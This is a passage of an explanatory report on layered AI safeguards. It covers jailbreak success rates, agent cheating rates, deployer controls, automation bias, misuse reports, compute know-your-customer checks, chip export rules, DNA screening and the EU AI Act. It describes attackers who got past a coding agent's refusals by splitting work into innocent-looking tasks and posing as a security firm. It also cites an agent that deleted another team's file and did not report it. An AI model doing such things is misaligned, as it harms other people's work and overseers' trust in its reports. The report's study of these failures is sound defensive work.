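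AISI links this progress to the extra layers several companies had added, including real-time monitors and faster repairs. More capable models were not generally harder to attack. Across the models in one contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so safeguards do not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable.

The improvement was also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies puts the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

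Seven hours is a small obstacle for a professional, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it in minutes. AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but argues that they can delay a dangerous ability from becoming easily and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to strengthen the outer layers, for example by extending DNA screening.

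In 2026, the research group FAR.AI found wide differences between companies' safeguards. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in July, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that leading developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards could meet it without inventing new ones.

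That same month, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five exchanges. Their attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model was fully resistant. This result and FAR.AI's can both be right, because a chatbot may reveal some forbidden information without giving an attacker the reliable help that FAR.AI was looking for.

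The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by the security company Gray Swan. The first two columns of results show the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The third shows the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
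| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These rates are for single attempts, whereas the older figure of one success in two allowed ten. If attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten would mean about 6.7% for each attempt. By the same calculation, ten attempts at biological misuse would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% against Gemini 4 Neon. The older tests also used different attacks, so the comparison cannot show how much safeguards have improved.

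In Gray Swan's public contest in late November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About a quarter of the participants made at least one successful attack, and 2.8% of all attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, a company using Nemotron would face about 38 times as many successful attacks as one using GPT-6.1 Terra, given the same number of attempts.

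### When the agent is the problem

The cheating rates concern a different kind of failure, in which nobody is trying to misuse the system but the agent breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of its task while appearing to finish it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

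Gray Swan built the tests to make cheating possible, so an agent doing routine office work will probably cheat less often. Even so, 0.8% is high for a system that carries out thousands of tasks a day. A rule that the agent could delete only its own team's files would have prevented the file's deletion, while a filter for weapons questions would not have. The deployer is the one who can set such a rule.

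### What deployers and users can do

Apart from anything the law requires of them, deployers and users have these practical means:

| | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Configure | Choose the model; limit its topics, tools, files and spending; decide which actions need approval | Decide which accounts and files to connect; set limits on a task |
| Check | Test the whole product on its own cases; review a sample of conversations and actions | Compare important claims with another source; inspect what an agent has changed |
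| Stop | Suspend an account; cancel the agent's passwords; switch to a process without AI | Interrupt the task; withdraw access; decline to act on an answer |
| Report | Send failures and jailbreaks to the developer; warn affected customers | Tell the deployer what happened and keep a copy |

Limits on access are usually the most dependable of these, because they work even when the model misunderstands its instructions. A travel company can give its hotel-booking agent a payment card with a low limit, so that the loss stays small if the agent goes wrong or a stranger takes control of it. Telling the agent to spend carefully leaves the decision to the component that may fail. For the same reason, a deployer should be able to cancel the card directly with the bank.

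Public comparisons can help a deployer choose a model, but they cover only some risks. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model cannot top the index by refusing everything. The index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out privacy, bias and manipulation, which may matter more to a bank or a school, and does not yet test whether an agent will misuse its tools. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. The index therefore does not measure any filters that a deployer adds to an open-weight model.

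Users have less power than deployers and usually less information. They can check an answer in a subject they know, but they often ask AI systems about subjects they don't. A patient, for example, may be unable to tell whether a plausible dose is wrong. A deployer that relies on patients to catch such errors is relying on the people least able to catch them. It could instead have a pharmacist check the doses, or prevent the system from suggesting any.

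Reports from users and deployers are also the developer's best chance to learn about failures its monitoring cannot recognise. For example, a customer will notice at once that a hotel was booked for the wrong week, but the booking may look normal to the developer. The customer normally complains to the travel company, so the developer learns of the fault only if the company passes the complaint on.

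### Human review and automation bias

As a final safeguard, companies often have a person approve what the AI system proposes. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers now make users confirm an agent's plan before it acts. How much protection this adds depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, without checking.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that announced most of the events needing a response, and they knew it could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, even though the instruments showed it. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events.

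Suppose an aid misses 10% of events and the person responds to every event it announces. The product rule would multiply the aid's 10% by the unaided person's 3%, giving a joint miss rate of 0.3%. But if the person misses 41% of the events that the aid misses, the joint rate is 4.1%, which is worse than the person's 3% when working alone. In this example, the pair does better than the person alone only if the aid misses fewer than about 7% of events. The experiment used students and a simple simulator, so these percentages should not be applied directly to AI products, but it shows that adding a layer can make the whole system worse.

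Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, and very experienced ones 45%.

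A user who approves an agent's plan may be in a worse position than either group. The radiologists could examine the scan and the students could read the instruments, but the user often sees only the agent's summary of the plan. If the summary leaves out that a file belongs to another team, even a careful user will approve deleting it. Review works better as a separate layer when the reviewer can see evidence that the agent did not write, such as the file system's list of who owns each file.

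Frequent approval requests wear reviewers down, so a deployer can let the agent take easily undone steps without approval and require it only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to refuse. A hospital that expects a clerk to approve 300 AI-drafted letters an hour allows 12 seconds for each, which is too short to check a letter against the patient's record.

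### What misuse reports reveal

Developers sometimes publish accounts of misuse they found in their own records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, closing accounts and warning victims as it went.

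The refusals failed against these small tasks, but the account review detected the activity. For organisations the group had already entered, the review came too late to prevent the attack, though it limited the damage. The remaining layer was the targeted organisations' own security, which seems to have stopped most of the attempts.

A report of this kind can also help other companies search their own records for the same pattern. Attackers can read it too, so developers have a good reason to leave out some details of how they detected the misuse. They also have a less good reason to be selective, protecting their reputation, which favours publishing cases that show their monitoring works and omitting embarrassing ones, such as misuse they missed for a year.

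Most public safety data on AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA. Outside evaluators correct some of the resulting bias, and embedded assessors, who work inside a company, may be able to correct more. But Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. A company may therefore keep claiming that a safeguard works after its own staff have seen it fail.

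### Estimating the misuse that nobody detects

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. That count is consistent with a total of about 50 networks if its monitoring caught 80% of them, or about 400 if it caught 10%. The count could rise because misuse became more common or because OpenAI got better at finding it, and a fall would be just as hard to interpret. Even several years without a biological attack would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, because few people may have tried and those who did may have failed at the laboratory work.

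A developer can partly measure how much misuse its monitoring misses. Its testers can open ordinary accounts, misuse the service without warning the monitoring team, and record how many of the accounts the team finds and how long it takes. This gives a detection rate for the methods the testers thought of. Real attackers may use other methods, but a team that misses half of the planted accounts is probably missing many real ones.

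Another way to estimate total misuse is to compare two independent sources of reports, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by seeing how many they catch twice. Suppose monitoring finds 40 cases of misuse in a year and outsiders report 20, including 10 that monitoring also found. Monitoring therefore found half of the outsiders' cases. If it found half of all cases, there were about 80, and about 30 escaped both sources. Like the product rule, this estimate assumes independence. If both sources mostly notice careless attackers, they will overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total will be higher than 80.

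For outsiders to make such estimates, developers would have to publish how each case came to light, and preferably how long the misuse had lasted before anyone noticed. They could do this without naming customers or revealing how their detection systems work. But neither method would count misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer.

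## The record of cloud, chip, hosting and DNA-synthesis companies

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer. But that person probably downloaded the model from a hosting platform, may have rented chips to modify it, and would have to buy materials to turn its answers into a biological weapon. The companies that supply these things can refuse a customer even if the model's safeguards fail. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but a chip maker loses most of its control when it sells the chip, and a hosting platform loses most of its control when someone downloads the model.

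### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. It would apply only to very large purchases, at first those big enough to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The check would work like this:

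1. The provider calculates how much computing the customer is buying. It already knows the type of chip and bills by the hour. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, rented for 100 days, can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times the usual estimate for GPT-4.
2. The provider sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that it can finish its checks before the customer gets there.
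3. The customer names its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and says what the computing is for. The provider compares the names with company registers and sanctions lists.
4. The provider reports customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government, such as a company with unclear funding or one that wants far more computing than today's leading models need.
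5. The provider watches for changes. A customer that said it would only run a finished model may start using its chips in a way that looks like training. The provider can then ask questions or suspend access.

Orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so a customer could not easily place one unnoticed. It is harder for the provider to learn what the customer does with the chips. Cloud contracts generally stop providers from looking at customers' code and data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. Providers can still see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that this information is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one at scale, and to measure how much computing each takes. The information would not reveal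 whether a biology model was learning to design vaccines or toxins, so the provider depends on the customer to be honest about that.

A threshold this high also misses most of the misuse discussed so far. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss small but dangerous models, and leave those to other safeguards. The scheme is better suited to finding a company that is secretly training a very capable model. It might also hinder an AI agent that tried to rent computing for itself, since the provider would check that its customer was a real legal entity. The identity check would have to cover smaller purchases to do this, and Egan and Heim suggest a lighter version for cloud customers in general.

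Companies may ignore reporting rules, as American banks largely did from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Bank customers also split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide its purchases among several cloud companies, although training works best on one closely connected cluster. Cloud companies could look for such customers by comparing records, but US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Cryptographic methods could let two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

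### From proposals to the November 2026 rule

A 2021 executive order required the US Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it would have imposed identity checks, monitoring and reporting on American providers and their foreign resellers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the draft. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the parts that dealt with training AI models.

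Congress took up the narrower question of China's access to American chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns rented chips, by 369 votes to 22. In June 2026 two members introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

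The department issued a new rule before either bill became law. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using rentals to avoid the restrictions on physical shipments.

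The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

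"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of full speed, which is typical of large training runs, that many H100s would take about two years to perform as many operations as were used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. It also counts the capacity a customer can use at one time, whereas their proposal counted the total used over a project.

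A supplier mainly has to know who owns its customers' customers. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by not asking. It needs to learn which companies will use the data centre, where their ultimate parents are based and how much computing they will receive. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so a seller cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the original sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership.

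Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The rule is a narrow layer of AI safety because it applies according to where a company has its headquarters and how much computing it gets. A Chinese firm training a harmless translation model may need a licensed supplier, while an American group training a model to break into computers does not. The rule could still lead data centres to hire the staff and keep the records that a broader check would need. It is only weeks old, so nobody can yet say how well suppliers comply.

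### Export licences and smuggled chips

A chip maker knows its direct buyer and where it ships the goods. An export licence adds conditions to the sale. Under a rule published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the US government considers exports of some advanced chips to China case by case. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it leaves, and applicants to list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences.

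The laboratory can confirm what a shipment contains, but not where it goes next. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia and Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have reached China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, but the company reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reports. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

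These cases prove that chips get past the licence system, but they give little idea of how many. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range is a reason to want a way to check where chips are after they are sold. In November 2026 the government took the cruder step of requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. According to Stan, buyers with US headquarters are exempt as long as the seller files monthly reports.

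### Location checks and monitoring built into chips

A trusted server can check how far away a chip is by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A reply from Beijing to a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds, so a faster reply would show that the chip was not in Beijing.

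A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since the network may just have been busy. A chip that never replies may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or in storage. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. Even so, a chip maker could learn a good deal if all 5,000 of a customer's chips stopped replying in the same week.

The basic technology for checking a chip's location is available. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators track the location and condition of their chips, but installation is optional, and smugglers would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed making location checks a condition of export. These checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same location no matter who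 is renting it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes supplementing customer checks with hardware-based monitoring, in which chips automatically log large-scale use and send a summary to an oversight body. Inspectors could compare these summaries with the cloud company's own records, which would help if the company was careless or dishonest. But the owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. A reporting system built into every chip would also attract attackers, and one flaw could disable monitoring everywhere at once, a common-cause failure. The proposal is only a design, and its value depends on how well it performs in tests against hardware owners who want to defeat it.

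### Model-hosting platforms

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can examine the files people upload, read their descriptions and see which accounts download them, but it cannot see what anyone does with a model after downloading it. Its main powers are to refuse or remove a model, close an account, or gate a model. To download a gated model, people must share contact details, accept conditions or wait for approval. On Hugging Face, the uploader usually decides whether to gate a model.

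Hugging Face's staff cannot test every upload for dangerous abilities, so they rely heavily on descriptions and complaints. In June 2022 the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist message board, after its creator had used it to post thousands of messages on that board. More than a thousand people had already downloaded the model, and copies remained available elsewhere.

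Releasing a model's weights only to approved applicants has the same weakness, since any one of them can pass the weights on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, which made the model slightly harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies.

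Removal can also move the problem to another company. Civitai, a platform for image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that users then re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. Casual users of Civitai no longer came across such models, but determined users could still find many of them on Hugging Face.

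Moderators also have to decide which models to remove. Hugging Face lists thousands of models whose names indicate that their refusals have been removed. People want these models for abuse, but also to write crime fiction or study how refusals work. To be consistent, moderators might focus on models altered for a specific serious harm and remove them quickly. Removing a model in its first hour may prevent most downloads, but removing it after a year mainly affects latecomers.

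### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can run two checks that use different information. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and a specialist reviews close matches, because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with ordinary ones. The company also checks that the customer exists, works where they say they work, and has a plausible reason for the order, since a virologist at a university may need a sequence that a stranger with a private address should not receive.

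For years American suppliers screened DNA orders voluntarily, but on 5 November 2026 the US government issued a national screening policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

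The policy does not bind private companies or individuals who receive no federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress could close this gap with legislation that has already been drafted, presumably the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) explains that the bill would require gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that it would provide for audits, help suppliers detect orders split among several of them, and allow fines of up to $750,000 for organisations.

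Some critics support the policy but see other gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told *Science* that the policy exempts very short sequences and that a buyer could spread purchases over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that researchers can alter organisms without ordering DNA. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace old machines, but the policy does not require them to.

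The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American DNA-synthesis firms already apply the standards in the Senate bill. But in an FBI-approved test in 2023, Esvelt and colleagues sent 38 suppliers disguised orders that they should have stopped, and 36 filled them. The testers knew how screening worked, so suppliers would probably be more likely to stop a novice's undisguised order, and screening may have improved since. The result is still the best reason for the government to test suppliers itself instead of accepting their written policies.

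*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological security. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants would-be attackers to remain uncertain about which suppliers are lax. If 80% of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks one at random has a 20% chance of finding one that does not, and a refused order may be reported to the police. An attacker with a list of the suppliers that don't screen would avoid that risk. This is a good reason to publish results for the industry as a whole and send each supplier its own results privately.

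### Why DNA screening can hold when AI safeguards fail

A supplier screens the order rather than the conversation that led to it, so its miss rate would stay the same even if Anthropic's classifiers failed completely. Few other layers in this field are so clearly separate from the model.

AI can also weaken screening, so the two layers are not completely separate. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that some screening software did not recognise them. Software makers issued an update that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins. A chatbot could also help a customer deceive a supplier, which is why SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help users get past screening. If a model supplied both the instructions and a way past screening, a single failure would defeat both layers.

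DNA-synthesis screening also does not prevent cyberattacks, fraud or other harms that don't require a laboratory. Gronvall calls it one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

### Cost, surveillance, power and displacement

Customer checks can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They argue that a check limited to the largest computing purchases would affect only a handful of rich companies. That argument was stronger in 2023, when few models were as large as GPT-4, than it is under a rule that starts at about 760 older chips. Public bodies bear much of the cost of DNA-synthesis checks. The US government assigned the new policy to its standards institute,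 NIST, without enough money to run it, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the funds will come. Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

Customers may also object to surveillance. A company that rents chips does not want its provider, let alone the government, to know what it is building. The proposals limit surveillance by relying on billing information and company records, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers should often keep the records themselves and hand them over only when the law requires it. This is a reasonable answer for a large corporation, but it is less convincing for a researcher whose DNA orders and home address end up in a supplier's files, or for a customer flagged by a bank-style "high-risk" profile because of the country its directors come from.

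A few companies with the power to refuse service could misuse it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent computing to AI developers and also compete with them, so they could benefit from suspending a rival's account. Governments could also abuse this power to cut off critics or foreign competitors. An outside body could set the criteria for refusal and hear appeals, but it would have to resist the industry's influence. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the risks of DNA screening law, even though the industry supports such a law. Checks with a narrow purpose and published criteria are harder to abuse than a general power to refuse dangerous customers.

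The strongest practical objection is that customers can move to suppliers that do not check. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services partly because it would encourage China to build its own and leave the United States knowing less about what Chinese developers were doing. A supplier that keeps a customer can monitor that customer and suspend it later. They thought American companies' large market share would make national rules effective for a while, but that lasting success needed other countries to adopt similar rules.

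Hopkins expects the American market to lead some foreign DNA suppliers to screen their customers. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories has to meet American requirements, and may find it simpler to screen everyone. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures. Switching suppliers also has drawbacks for the customer, because the new supplier may be slower, more expensive or less reliable. These drawbacks are often enough to stop a novice, but a state with its own laboratories and chip factories can accept them or do without outside suppliers.

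## What laws and standards require of each actor

Rules on chips and DNA apply to companies at the edges of the AI value chain. Broader laws apply to the companies that build AI models and put them into products. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these, but much of it does not apply yet. Legal requirements also don't show whether companies comply. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that a few jurisdictions were starting to make some voluntary practices legally required.

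### The roles in the EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the Act's definitions of the actors. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is therefore a provider in EU law, though people in the industry would often call it a deployer.

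Suppose a software company uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system (the "product maker" from here on), and the supermarket is the deployer. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, along with education, credit and law enforcement, so the product maker and the supermarket will have extra duties. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a job application has no such duties.

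### What model developers must do

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give product makers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

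Product makers receive less information than the authorities do. The Commission's list of what they should get includes the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and where the training data came from, but not test results. A product maker that wants to know how often the model's refusals fail may have to argue that the failure rate is one of the "limitations" the developer must explain.

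Developers of free and open-source models with public weights do not have to supply either kind of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may try to show that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training.

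Developers of these models have four further duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. The duties are the same for an open-weight model, even though its developer has fewer ways to fulfil them after release.

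Article 55 does not mention layers, and a developer could in principle comply with a single safeguard if that reduced the risk enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires a company to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

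The Code's examples of safeguards are close to the layers that researchers have tested. They include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, opening access in stages starting with vetted users, and giving other actors tools to reduce the risk. A company may choose among these, but its safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The Code does not set a maximum miss rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

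### When someone who changes a model takes on its duties

A downstream developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is large. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the central test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The new provider has to document only what it changed and the data it added.

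This threshold protects the thousands of companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it misses the changes that matter most to safety. The longest fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments would need to be about 600 times longer to reach a third of the original training. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less fine-tuning. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk, since its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

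A better trigger for this duty might be the removal of a safeguard, however little computing the change takes. Criminals would ignore such a duty, but it would give legitimate companies a reason to test for weakened refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can cause by accident.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer of a model built into another company's product remains responsible for the model unless it has expressly excluded the EU market. In that case, the company that brings the model to the EU becomes responsible instead.

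### Product makers and deployers

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A few days before that date, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the main duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

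From then on, product makers must manage risks, test for accuracy and security, and monitor their systems after sale. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the product maker's instructions and appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. Our supermarket would have to keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell its workers and job applicants that it was using the tool. If it had reason to think the tool was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using it and inform the product maker and the authorities. Public bodies, and some private deployers such as banks that use AI to assess credit, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system.

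These rules would make human oversight a legally required layer of defence, but Article 26 does not require the deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A supermarket could train a recruiter, give her the authority to overrule the tool's rankings of applicants, and still not notice that she accepts all of them.

A few duties already apply. Since August 2026, product makers have had to ensure that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to label deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' emotions to choose advertisements. As the deployer, the shop must put up a clear notice. Product makers must also put invisible, machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. They had until 2 December to add the marks to systems already on the market, but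 deployers had no extra time for notices.

A ban that began on the same day divides responsibility differently. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. According to Cooley, a provider also breaks it if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of how the system works and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must therefore guard against foreseeable misuse, while the deployer is responsible only for its own intentions. This seems sensible, because the provider can build the filter but cannot know what each customer intends.

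### Passing information along the chain

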